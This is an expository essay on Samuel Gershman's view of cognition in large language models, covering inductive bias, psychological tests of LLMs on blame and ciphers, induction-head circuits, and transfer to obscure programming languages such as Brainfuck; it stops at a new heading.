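# Samuel Gershman on cognition in large language models

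## Gershman's account of human intelligence and his writing on AI

Samuel Gershman is a professor of psychology at Harvard who builds computational models of learning, memory, decision-making and perception. He received his doctorate from Princeton in 2013 and joined Harvard in 2015, according to The Transmitter's short biography, *Samuel Gershman*. In between, he spent two years at MIT. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum as one of his two advisers there. Tenenbaum has been a regular co-author since.

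No single essay sets out Gershman's view of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so readers have to piece it together from several works. The Gershman Lab's publication list includes experiments on how LLMs assign responsibility and how they pick up structure from their input, a position paper on how models should learn to reason, proposals to test machines on unfamiliar games, and an essay on AI in science. He has also written with the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick about machine understanding. Nearly all of these works have co-authors, and those with many are only weak evidence of what Gershman would say alone. The two most relevant works he wrote by himself, a book from 2021 and a short essay from 2024, barely discuss LLMs, but they explain what he thinks intelligence is and what he thinks AI owes to the brain.

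### How a language model learns

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Engineers start with random weights and an enormous store of text, which they cut into words and parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every piece that might come next. If it gave the actual next piece a probability of p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Developers usually then train the network further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and on problems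 whose solutions a program can check.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the model can still learn a task from its input. Given the text "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", an LLM will very probably continue with "maison", though the text never mentions French. Researchers call this in-context learning. The two word pairs fit the rule "translate into French", but they fit the rule "translate into French twice, then switch to Spanish" equally well. A model that continues with "maison" must therefore have some bias toward the first rule that doesn't come from the examples.

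### Inductive bias and approximation bias

Gershman calls such a preference inductive bias, and it is the first of two principles in his account of the human mind. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Gershman (2021) asks how people can be so clever and so error-prone at once. He answers that the errors come from a brain that does well under tight limits. Any system that draws conclusions from limited data needs inductive bias to constrain its hypotheses before the data arrive. Any system with limited time, memory and energy also has to approximate, and the systematic error that results is approximation bias, the second principle.

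Bayes' rule gives the first principle an exact form. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration. P(h) is the prior, the learner's degree of belief in h before seeing anything. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing these data if h were true. Griffiths, Zhu and Grant (2024), in *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, treat the prior as a way to describe a learner's inductive biases.

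A small example, in the style of a number game that Tenenbaum devised, shows how much the prior affects a learner's conclusion. Someone picks a secret rule that fits some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, then draws four of those numbers at random, putting each back before the next draw. The draws are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Two candidate rules are "even numbers", which has 50 members, and "powers of two", which has 6, counting from 2 up to 64. The chance of these exact draws is (1/50)^4 under the first rule and (1/6)^4 under the second, so the likelihoods favor powers of two by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. A learner who initially thought "even numbers" ten times more plausible would still end up favoring "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

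The rule "powers of two except 32" has only 5 members and also fits all four draws, so by the same arithmetic it beats the plain rule by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. Practically nobody would guess it, but the only reason to reject it is a prior against odd rules. If the learner starts out thinking the plain rule is 100 times more plausible, the plain rule is still ahead by about 48 to 1 after four draws. It would take 26 draws in all, none of them 32, for the odd rule to pull ahead. This inductive bias also produces mistakes, because the odd rule is occasionally the true one.

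Approximation bias arises from the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which covers every possible hypothesis. There are 2^100 possible sets of whole numbers between 1 and 100, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. No brain or computer can go through them all, so a real learner considers only a handful. Someone who thinks only of "even numbers" will give the wrong answer when the right one is "powers of two", even with a sensible prior. From the outside, this kind of error can look like one caused by the prior. In an interview with John (2025), in *On Cellular Complexity and the Future of Biological Intelligence*, Gershman described his research as the study of what a system can usefully do with a small amount of data, a small number of thoughts and a small number of memories.

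Alluding to Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, Gershman raises the objection that a clever theorist can find some limit to excuse any mistake. He replies that the project succeeds only if the same few principles explain many errors that look unrelated. This test is fair but demanding. Stated generally, the two principles are close to truths of logic, but specific claims about which biases people have can be false and need to be tested by experiment.

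Gershman states the first principle for both natural and artificial systems, so it covers LLMs. But LLMs work under different limits than people do. They are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they don't have to run on as little energy as a brain. If an LLM makes a mistake that people also make, it may do so for a different reason, perhaps because it learned the mistake from human writing.

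### The 2017 program for human-like machines

In 2021 Gershman still thought machines plainly lacked common sense. One of his examples was an old puzzle for machine translation, the sentence "The box is in the pen". He reported that Google Translate rendered "pen" in German as *Stift*, a writing pen, which is by far the more common meaning but obviously wrong here. LLMs now routinely handle such sentences. The thinking behind the example goes back to a long article he had written with three colleagues some years earlier.

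In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2016) compared the neural networks of the day with what psychologists knew about children. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2017 with a set of commentaries. Gershman and his coauthors contrasted two ideas of learning. On one, learning means finding patterns that predict a label or a reward. On the other, it means building a model of how the world works, which the learner can use to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They held that human thought is mainly model building, and that networks were mainly finding patterns.

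They then listed the ingredients they thought machines lacked. Two appear in infancy. Intuitive physics is the grasp that objects persist, are solid and don't jump about. Intuitive psychology is the grasp that other people have goals and beliefs. It lets a child watching an expert play a video game work out which objects are good and which are bad without touching the controls. Other ingredients concern learning: building causal models, making new ideas by recombining old parts (compositionality), and using past tasks to learn new ones faster (learning-to-learn). The last concerns speed. Planning with a rich model is slow, so they proposed that people also rely on quick learned responses, of the kind neural networks are good at.

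Two challenges illustrated the gap between neural networks and people. The first used handwritten characters. Networks matched people at classifying images of the digits 0 to 9, but the standard training set contained about 6,000 examples of each digit, while people can learn a new character from one example. They can also draw new examples of that character, break it into strokes, and invent other characters in the same style.

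The second challenge was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo before freezing. *Building machines that learn and think like people* reports that DeepMind's program DQN, which learned from the screen image and the score, had reached human level on 29 of 49 Atari games. On Frostbite, however, it scored less than a tenth of what a professional player did, even though it had practiced for about 924 hours and the player for about two. The paper adds that a person who knows the game can switch at once to a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would have to learn all over again.

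This is out of date as a report on what machines can do. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on every game in the standard Atari set, including Frostbite. It needed billions of frames of play, though, so the point about how much experience a machine requires still held. Lake and colleagues expected future networks to look very different and perhaps to acquire the missing ingredients. They also wrote that their article had little bearing on AI that makes no attempt to resemble human thought, so an LLM that does well without resembling a child doesn't refute them.

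The commentators mostly liked the list of ingredients but disagreed about where they should come from and what form they take. Botvinick and colleagues, then at DeepMind, accepted that machines need models of the world but wanted them to build those models themselves, with as little hand engineering as possible. Others doubted that people hold coherent theories rather than fragments, or that symbols are the right way to represent them. In their reply, *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) declined to take sides in what they regarded as classic debates and looked for ways past them. This was consistent with the original article, which had left open whether infants learn the early ingredients or are born with them. But leaving that open makes the program harder to test, because a network that learns an ingredient from enough text counts as a success for both the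 program and its critics.

Tenenbaum, at least, has since taken a firmer position. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) contrasts "scaling up", in which companies train on more and more data and hope that reasoning emerges, with "growing up", in which a machine starts with the ability to model the world and later uses language to extend that ability. He limits the LLM to translating a verbal description into a probabilistic program, which is code that represents a situation and its uncertainties. A separate procedure then runs the code to draw conclusions.

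In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged which color would fall off more if someone bumped it. An LLM turned the same descriptions into code for a physics simulation, and the simulations predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier model had predicted judgments about pictures. A later prototype writes a new small model for each problem. When it receives the winners of a series of canoe races, and then the information that one paddler had just had an energy drink, it adds the drink to its model and re-estimates everyone's strength. Tenenbaum reports that its answers came much closer to people's than those of an LLM reasoning in words alone.

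Tenenbaum acknowledges that these demonstrations are small and that human scientists wrote at least part of the code in each domain with a highly predictive model. His evidence that LLMs alone do badly at judging block towers comes from a January 2025 study, which is old for this field. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that the hybrid works than to the claim that LLMs need it. The essay also can't be taken as Gershman's opinion, since he is not among the collaborators Tenenbaum credits, although the two have published together on agents that synthesize world models.

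### What AI took from the brain

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) looked at the history and concluded that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, while ideas had flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Many researchers hold instead that neuroscience has driven progress in AI and that more neuroscience will drive more progress, a claim Anthony Zador and colleagues made in strong terms in 2023.

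One of his cases is the convolutional network, which came to dominate computer vision and is the usual example of AI inspired by biology. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that each respond to light in one region of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima drew on their recordings to design an artificial network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a practical version in 1989. All such networks are built on the assumption that the cells in a layer are shifted copies of one another, each responding to the same pattern in a different place.

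Hubel and Wiesel had found that the regions differed in shape from cell to cell and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. The assumption that every unit detects the same pattern was false, but it was useful because it lets the network learn one small set of weights and apply it everywhere, which greatly reduces how much it has to learn. Copying the cortex more faithfully would have lost that advantage.

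Gershman also argues more generally that nobody can find a computational principle in a recording of neurons without knowing what kind of structure to look for, and that this knowledge has usually come from elsewhere. Neuroscientists took up information theory, for example, after Claude Shannon developed it in his work on communication. A defender of brain-inspired AI can answer that inspiration is always loose but still counts. Gershman agrees that it is loose, but thinks this risks making the word "inspiration" meaningless. He examines only two cases in detail, so the essay is more convincing as a challenge to the standard story than as proof of a rule about the whole history.

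LLMs fit Gershman's side of the argument rather well. They use an architecture called the transformer, which Zador himself called "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" because he saw very little in it that he would expect to find in a brain (interview with Middlebrooks, 2024, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*).

Gershman suggests looking for convergence between engineering and neuroscience. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists later find signs of it in the brain, that is a good clue that the method is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He grants that this is only a clue, since resembling the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good. Some of his recent work takes this approach, including a 2026 paper with Kazuki Irie on a simplified kind of transformer, subtitled "from machine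 learning to neurobiology".

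## What psychological tests and internal probes show about a language model

When a language model does well on a psychological test, people tend to draw one of three conclusions. The most modest is that the model gives human-like answers, with the same successes and mistakes. A stronger conclusion is that it reaches those answers by a human-like procedure. The third is that it has the general ability the test is meant to measure, so it would also succeed on cases quite unlike the ones it was given.

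One of these claims can be true when another is false. A pocket calculator has the general ability to multiply, but it doesn't multiply the way people do. A student who has memorized last year's exam gives the right answers without having the ability. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that matching behavior alone can't establish a matching procedure, since very different procedures can produce the same answers. They recommend tests on which rival explanations predict different answers. Gershman and his co-authors were building such tests before the current generation of chatbots.

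### Shortcuts in a sentence classifier

In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) studied InferSent, a 2017 neural network far more specialized than an LLM. It takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. After training on about 550,000 labeled pairs, it classified about 85% of new pairs correctly, compared with 54% for a simpler network that ignored word order. This gap might suggest that InferSent had learned how word order affects meaning.

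To check this, the team wrote sentence pairs that a system can classify reliably only by attending to word order. The premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man". The two hypotheses contain the same words, so a system that ignores order has to give both the same label and can't score above 50% on a balanced set of such pairs. The team generated about 44,000 pairs by swapping in other people and adjectives. In some pairs the hypothesis used the same words as the premise, in others it exchanged "more" and "less", and in the rest it added "not".

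InferSent scored 50%, 50% and 45% on these types, and its mistakes were systematic. It labeled nearly all the more/less pairs as contradictions, although half are entailments. It nearly always predicted "entailment" when the hypothesis only rearranged the premise's words, and it leaned toward "contradiction" when the hypothesis added "not".

All three shortcuts worked well on the training data. Contradictions made up a third of the training pairs but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most word overlap. They made up 61% of the pairs containing words with opposite meanings and 58% of those containing a negation. The ordinary test pairs came from the same source, so the shortcuts worked there too. InferSent's 85% was therefore poor evidence of a general ability to work out what follows from a sentence.

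The team then retrained the network with 40,000 comparison pairs mixed into the original data. It got over 99% of new comparisons right and did as well as before on the original task. It scored 83% even when random vectors replaced the nouns, which is roughly like asking a person about made-up words. These results fit the explanation in the preliminary version of the work, *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018), which attributed InferSent's failure to poor and biased training data rather than to the network's design.

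In a further experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues let some noun phrases appear in only one type of comparison during training, then tested them in another type. The network's accuracy on these phrases was between 61% and 68%, lower than the roughly 96% it reached on phrases it had never seen. The researchers concluded that covering every word in every setting would take too much data to be practical, and that building in useful inductive biases looked more promising.

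They compared this weakness to belief bias, people's tendency to let their beliefs about the world interfere with logic. "Candy is more nutritious than broccoli" entails "broccoli is less nutritious than candy", but the entailment is harder to see because both sentences are false. Belief bias appears mostly in children and in adults under time pressure or mental load, and people can overcome it by reasoning more slowly, which InferSent couldn't do. The parallel is also inexact because the experiment varied the type of comparison in which a phrase appeared, not whether the comparison was believable. At most, the experiment shows a human-like error that may have a different cause.

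### Blame and credit in a team

Dasgupta and colleagues could search InferSent's training data for the source of its mistakes, but outsiders can't do that with most commercial LLMs. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) instead compared the answers of three LLMs with formulas that psychologists had already tested on people.

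Their task describes a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength S between 1 and 10 and an effort E between 0 and 1, and produces a force F = S × E. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. The LLM reads all these numbers and the outcome, then rates how much blame or credit a contestant deserves, from 0 to 10. In each of the 55 scenarios, the contestants had the same strength, the same effort or the same force. The human ratings came from an earlier study, *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023).

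The study compared how well seven formulas explain the ratings. Three use only a contestant's actual force (F), strength or effort (E), respectively. After a failure, blame is proportional to 10 − F in the force formula and to 1 − E in the effort formula. Three others are counterfactual, meaning that they depend on what could have happened instead. They use P, the share of higher effort levels, in steps of 0.01, at which a contestant would have made the lift succeed if the partner's force had stayed the same. One formula uses the contestant's own P, another uses 1 minus the partner's P, and the "both-agent" formula averages the two. The seventh, the ensemble, averages the effort and both-agent formulas.

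Suppose Ana has strength 10 and effort 0.3, Ben has strength 5 and effort 0.6, and the box weighs 9. Each produces a force of 3, for a total of 6, so they fail to lift it. They would have succeeded if Ana's effort had been at least 0.6, which is true of 41 of the 70 higher effort levels, so her P is 0.586. Ben's P is 0, because the total would have been only 8 even if he had used his full strength.

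| Formula | Ana's blame | Ben's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 7 | 7 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both-agent counterfactual | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Only the ratio within each row matters. Judged by force, Ana and Ben are equally to blame, whereas the ensemble assigns Ana about two and a half times as much blame as Ben. In scenarios like this one, people gave more blame to the stronger contestant, who tried less. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 gave both contestants about the same amount of blame.

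Across all scenarios, the ensemble formula fitted people best, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes, where 1 is a perfect fit. The force formula fitted the LLMs best overall, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 for GPT-4. When asked how large a bonus to give each contestant, people gave answers that followed effort (0.98 and 0.97), while GPT-4's answers again followed force (0.81 and 0.95).

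GPT-4o-mini's credit ratings for successful lifts correlated with people's at 0.89, but its blame ratings for failed lifts correlated with theirs at −0.11, so a researcher who had looked only at successes could have reached the opposite conclusion. Successes also do little to separate the formulas. In the follow-up study, *Actual or counterfactual?* by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, GPT-4's credit ratings fitted force at 0.82 and the ensemble at 0.79. For failures the figures were 0.71 and 0.34, so the evidence for force in the responsibility experiment comes mainly from blame ratings.

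A good fit also doesn't show that an LLM computes the formula. The prompt stated each contestant's force, and the LLM had to answer with a number immediately, without reasoning in writing first. It could easily use the stated force, but the counterfactual formulas require calculation. Xiang and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that internet text may emphasize results over effort and that LLMs may be poor at counterfactual reasoning. Their data aren't enough to distinguish among these explanations. The study is good evidence that the LLMs weren't weighing the contestants' contributions as people do, but weaker evidence about what they were doing instead.

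### Comparing a model with the ideal solution

Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, compares LLMs with the best possible solution to a problem rather than with people, an approach cognitive scientists call rational analysis. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024) reports on a talk in which he applied it to simple ciphers. GPT-4 could decode ROT13 but not ROT12. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer", and ROT12 moves each letter 12 places.

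*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. By Bayes' rule, how common the message is should make no difference when the cipher is known, because the likelihood of the coded text is 1 given the correct message and 0 given any other. It also should not matter that ROT13 is, according to the paper, over 100 times more common in internet text than ROT12.

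Griffiths's conclusion that the model wasn't actually shifting letters goes a little beyond the evidence. If a model shifts letters but sometimes gets one wrong, several messages could explain its garbled result, and it makes sense to favor the likelier ones. That would also produce higher scores on likely sentences. The results do show that GPT-4, when answering directly, had no reliable general ability to decode shift ciphers.

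In the same talk, Griffiths described a systematic error that people and LLMs share. Both give probabilities for combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B" that can't all be right. Some psychologists had attributed the human error to prior experience. Griffiths argued that LLMs lack that experience, so researchers should look for a better explanation of the human data. But if LLMs learned the error from human writing, the old explanation could still be correct for people.

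### Looking inside the model

All these experiments infer a procedure from answers. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, a group that includes Gershman, looked for the procedure itself. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, the words and word pieces an LLM reads. A head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token so far and gives token i the weight

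exp(q·k_i / √D) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √D),

where D is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on the weighted average of the values.

An induction head uses this mechanism to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains the invented name "Zorb Klim" and later "Zorb" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has added to "Klim" the information that "Zorb" came before it. At the second "Zorb", the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "Klim" and copies it forward. This makes the model more likely to predict "Klim" next.

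The trick fails when a token has had several different successors. In a sequence that repeats the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order, c leads to a in the second chunk and to b in the third, so a head that attends equally to everything that followed c can't predict which comes next. The team built longer sequences in the same way, using eight random tokens in four different orders, and harder ones from chunks that were themselves made of smaller chunks. Three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family learned to predict both kinds from the input alone.

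They did this with adaptive induction heads. Some heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk, while heads in earlier layers kept attending to all successors. To find out how the adaptive heads distinguish chunks, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a head's output. Probes on several heads classified whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one with over 90% accuracy. The team called these heads context matching heads.

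A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In an earlier study of LLMs tracing paths on a graph, the models' internal representations came to resemble the graph, and researchers took this to be how the models solved the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers the simpler explanation that ordinary induction heads account for the performance.

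To support a causal claim, researchers have to intervene on the model. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models dropped to chance and the largest got much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Removing the context-matching heads also hurt predictions far more than removing random heads did.

Their most informative experiment removed a single context-matching head and measured the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right chunk. This effect is much more specific than a general drop in accuracy, which almost any damage might cause. The main results also held in four other small models.

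The causal evidence covers only the artificial sequences. In ordinary sentences, such as one that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and later repeats "San", the team observed that adaptive heads favored the right city, but the team didn't remove any heads. They also acknowledge that their circuit may be too weak to handle abstract rules. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel studies such rules and traces a circuit with separate stages for abstraction, induction and retrieval. Transplanting internal activity between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% when the prompt contained no examples, which usefully complements experiments that only disable parts of a model.

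None of this makes the procedure human-like, and Saanum and colleagues didn't test people. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) do propose a similarity between attention and human memory. They suggest that the hippocampus stores keys, which are used to find memories, and that the neocortex stores values, which are the memories' contents. This could explain why people sometimes know that they know a name but can't produce it, because the cue matches a key without retrieving the value. They call these connections speculative and don't claim that the brain is a transformer or that an LLM remembers as a person does.

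### Contamination, prompts and new models

A common objection to tests of LLMs is contamination, the possibility that the training data included the test. This is a bigger problem for claims that LLMs resemble people or have general abilities than for claims that they differ from people. The human study of blame appeared in 2023, so some of the LLMs may have trained on it, but a model that had memorized its findings should have blamed the contestant who held back. Saanum and colleagues used random tokens, so their models can't have memorized the continuations. The models had surely trained on repetitive text, though, so the result shows them applying a familiar kind of pattern to new material. To test for more general abilities, other researchers use unfamiliar programming languages and games.

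Results also depend on the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers was zero for most shifts, but it averaged 32% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. McCoy and colleagues reply that they claim only that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others, so it's enough to use the same kind of prompt for easy and hard tasks. This is a good answer to the charge that they underestimated GPT-4, but another prompt could still shrink the gap between easy and hard cases. The blame study is more vulnerable to this objection because Xiang and colleagues varied the order of the contestants but not the basic instructions. They suggest that telling the LLM that the contestants will work together again might make it give more weight to effort.

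Models change quickly, and the responsibility studies used none released after 2024. The follow-up tested ten models from three companies. Within each family, larger models' judgments about failures tended to agree more with people's. Force still fit most of the models best, but the ensemble fit Qwen2.5-72B just as well, and Qwen2.5-7B gave more blame to contestants who had lifted more. These comparisons are weak evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering.

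The cipher results give some idea of which findings might hold for newer models. In late 2024 McCoy's group tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. Xiang and colleagues published their prompts, data and code, so anyone can test whether the same is true of blame by running the 55 scenarios on a current model.

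## Whether language models generalize as people do

A programmer who can sort a list in Python can usually work out how to sort one in an unfamiliar language, given a manual and some time. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that LLMs are much worse at this kind of transfer and that the way engineers train them is to blame. Gershman is one of the paper's four authors, and the Gershman Lab lists it under an earlier title, *General reasoning requires learning to reason from the get-go*. The argument runs as follows:

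1. Next-token prediction rewards any pattern that lowers the error, including shallow ones.
2. LLMs therefore tie their reasoning to the material they learned it from, and it transfers poorly.
3. Later training by reward can't fully undo this, because it starts from the pretrained model and stays close to it.
4. General reasoning therefore requires training by reward from the start, with knowledge stored separately.

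In the first step, for example, a network trained on "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" can lower its error by learning which kinds of symbol follow each other, without learning to add. Most text on the internet also gives results without the working, so training on it does little to favor a network that learns addition. The paper's example of the second step is that many models still count list positions from 0 when a user asks for Python code that counts from 1.

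### One task in two languages

The main evidence for poor transfer comes from two obscure programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. One task was to print a two-letter word, which in Python takes only `print("hi")`.

Brainfuck has eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells that all start at zero. The signs `>` and `<` move a pointer from cell to cell, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, a comma reads in a character, and a dot prints the character whose code is in the cell. Square brackets repeat what is between them until the current cell reaches zero. The code for h is 104 and the code for i is 105, so this program prints "hi":

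```
++++++++++[>++++++++++<-]>++++.+.
```

The first ten plus signs set the first cell to 10. Each pass through the loop adds 10 to the second cell and takes 1 from the first, so the second cell ends at 100. Four more plus signs make 104, the dot prints h, another plus sign makes 105, and the last dot prints i. To print "so" instead, a programmer would replace everything after the final `>` with 15 plus signs, a dot, four minus signs and a dot.

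The prompt gave each model the commands, the letter codes and up to ten worked examples. Han and colleagues tested six LLMs. These are the scores of GPT-4o and of o1, whose reasoning OpenAI had improved with training by reward:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word (10 examples) | 13% | 65% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five elements | 0% | 1% |
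| Befunge: print a two-letter word (10 examples) | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: compute a factorial | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |

The other four models did about as badly as GPT-4o in Brainfuck. Han and colleagues conclude that LLMs' reasoning overfits to their training data. The scores are also consistent with models understanding the method but miscounting symbols. A model that writes nine plus signs inside the loop instead of ten will print "^_" and get no credit. LLMs read text in chunks, which makes long runs of the same symbol hard to count, and these models couldn't run their programs to catch mistakes. The evidence on Fibonacci numbers is especially limited, since the paper lists only one test problem for them.

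The team didn't test people either. Few programmers working on paper would write a correct Brainfuck program to sort five numbers on their first attempt. The experiment shows a large gap between the models' performance in familiar and unfamiliar languages, but it doesn't show that the gap is smaller for people.

### What changes when a model can run its code

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used newer models and a better control, posing the same 80 problems in mainstream programming languages and in five obscure ones. The top models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any obscure language, even with five attempts and error messages. Three solved examples in the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

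Their breakdown of GPT-5.4's errors helps separate unfamiliar syntax from weak reasoning. In the three rarest languages, 70 to 100% of its attempts weren't valid programs. These languages include Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20% of the attempts were invalid, while 35 to 60% ran but gave the wrong output. The model knew enough syntax in these two languages but translated the algorithm badly.

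A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to coding agents, which are LLMs with software for editing files and running programs. The agents could test their code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4's scores changed completely:

| Language | Manual only | Five attempts with error messages | Coding agent |
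|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, Opus's Brainfuck score fell from 64 problems out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, except for Opus in Rust, which dropped to 55.

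The agents succeeded by relying on a language they already knew, as people do too. Programmers, for example, write compilers so that they don't have to write machine code by hand. A skeptic could object that this isn't transfer, but working out how to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a large part of transfer. The agents still had to get the rules of the new language right, or their generators would have produced incorrect code.

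The results for weaker agents fit Han and colleagues' view better. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on a standard test of repairing Python projects, close to Opus's 79.6%, but it averaged 11.3% on the four obscure languages, compared with 86.9% for Opus. An agent can therefore score high in familiar languages and still transfer poorly. Written advice to build a generator barely helped weaker agents. With a library of ready-made parts for generators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet apparently couldn't build the tools itself, and Haiku could make little use of them even when they were supplied.

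None of these languages was entirely new to the models. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the agents had never seen Brainfuck, and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has about 2,000 projects tagged with it, compared with some 685,000 for Python. In *CFLBench*, Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues address this contamination by inventing 19 small languages that share a vocabulary but differ in the order in which instructions run.

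### Whether pretraining holds reasoning back

The success of GPT-5.4 bears directly on the claim that reward can't repair what next-token prediction has done. Developers improve reasoning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries out answers and gets a numerical reward for good ones. To keep its output from turning into gibberish that happens to earn reward, they commonly maximize

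E[reward] − β × KL(new model ‖ pretrained model),

where E is the average over the model's own outputs, KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the penalty for moving away. Han and colleagues suspect that pretraining leaves a model in a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, and that the penalty keeps it there.

Han and colleagues tested this with the board game Go on a small 9×9 board. One program learned by RL alone, while others first imitated games by 100 top players and then improved by RL under the penalty. The RL-only program won 66% of its games when β was 0.1 and 92% when β was 0.5. The researchers accept that both approaches could reach the same strategy with no penalty and unlimited training.

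Go is also well suited to learning from scratch. On each turn, a player chooses one of at most 81 points or passes, and somebody wins every game, so even random play earns some reward. An LLM chooses each token from roughly 40,000, which allows about 10^46 ten-token sequences, nearly all of them useless.

Because of this, their language experiment used a small LLM that had already been pretrained in the ordinary way. The model answered multiple-choice questions about which vector is at right angles to a given one. Before extra training it got 89% of new questions right, and RL raised this to 93%. When the team trained it on correct answers without working before applying RL, it got every training question right but only 80% of the new ones. This is a reason for caution about training on answers alone, especially when the model goes through the same 100 questions 100 times, as it did here.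 It is weak evidence against pretraining on text, because every version of the model had been pretrained.

Han and colleagues propose training a network first on logic games and other artificial tasks that use few symbols, so that random attempts sometimes succeed. The vocabulary would then grow gradually. Engineers would later keep the network's middle layers and fit new outer layers for ordinary language. An external memory would hold facts, and the reasoning network would learn what to fetch from it and store in it. The network would process only a short stretch of text at a time. This short window is an inductive bias, meant to reduce the number of accidental patterns the network could learn.

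The paper considers the objection that knowledge and reasoning can't be separated. If someone pours very hot coffee into a cup, most people guess the cup is porcelain rather than metal, and it's hard to say whether they remembered this or worked it out. Han and colleagues reply that a reasoner may well store its conclusions as knowledge, as long as it can also reason without them. That seems right, but it supports having this ability, not any particular way of training it. GPT-5.4 and o1 both went through next-token prediction before RL, and both transferred far better than GPT-4o. The proposed method might still be more efficient, but the claim that general reasoning requires it now looks too strong.

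### Why test machines with games

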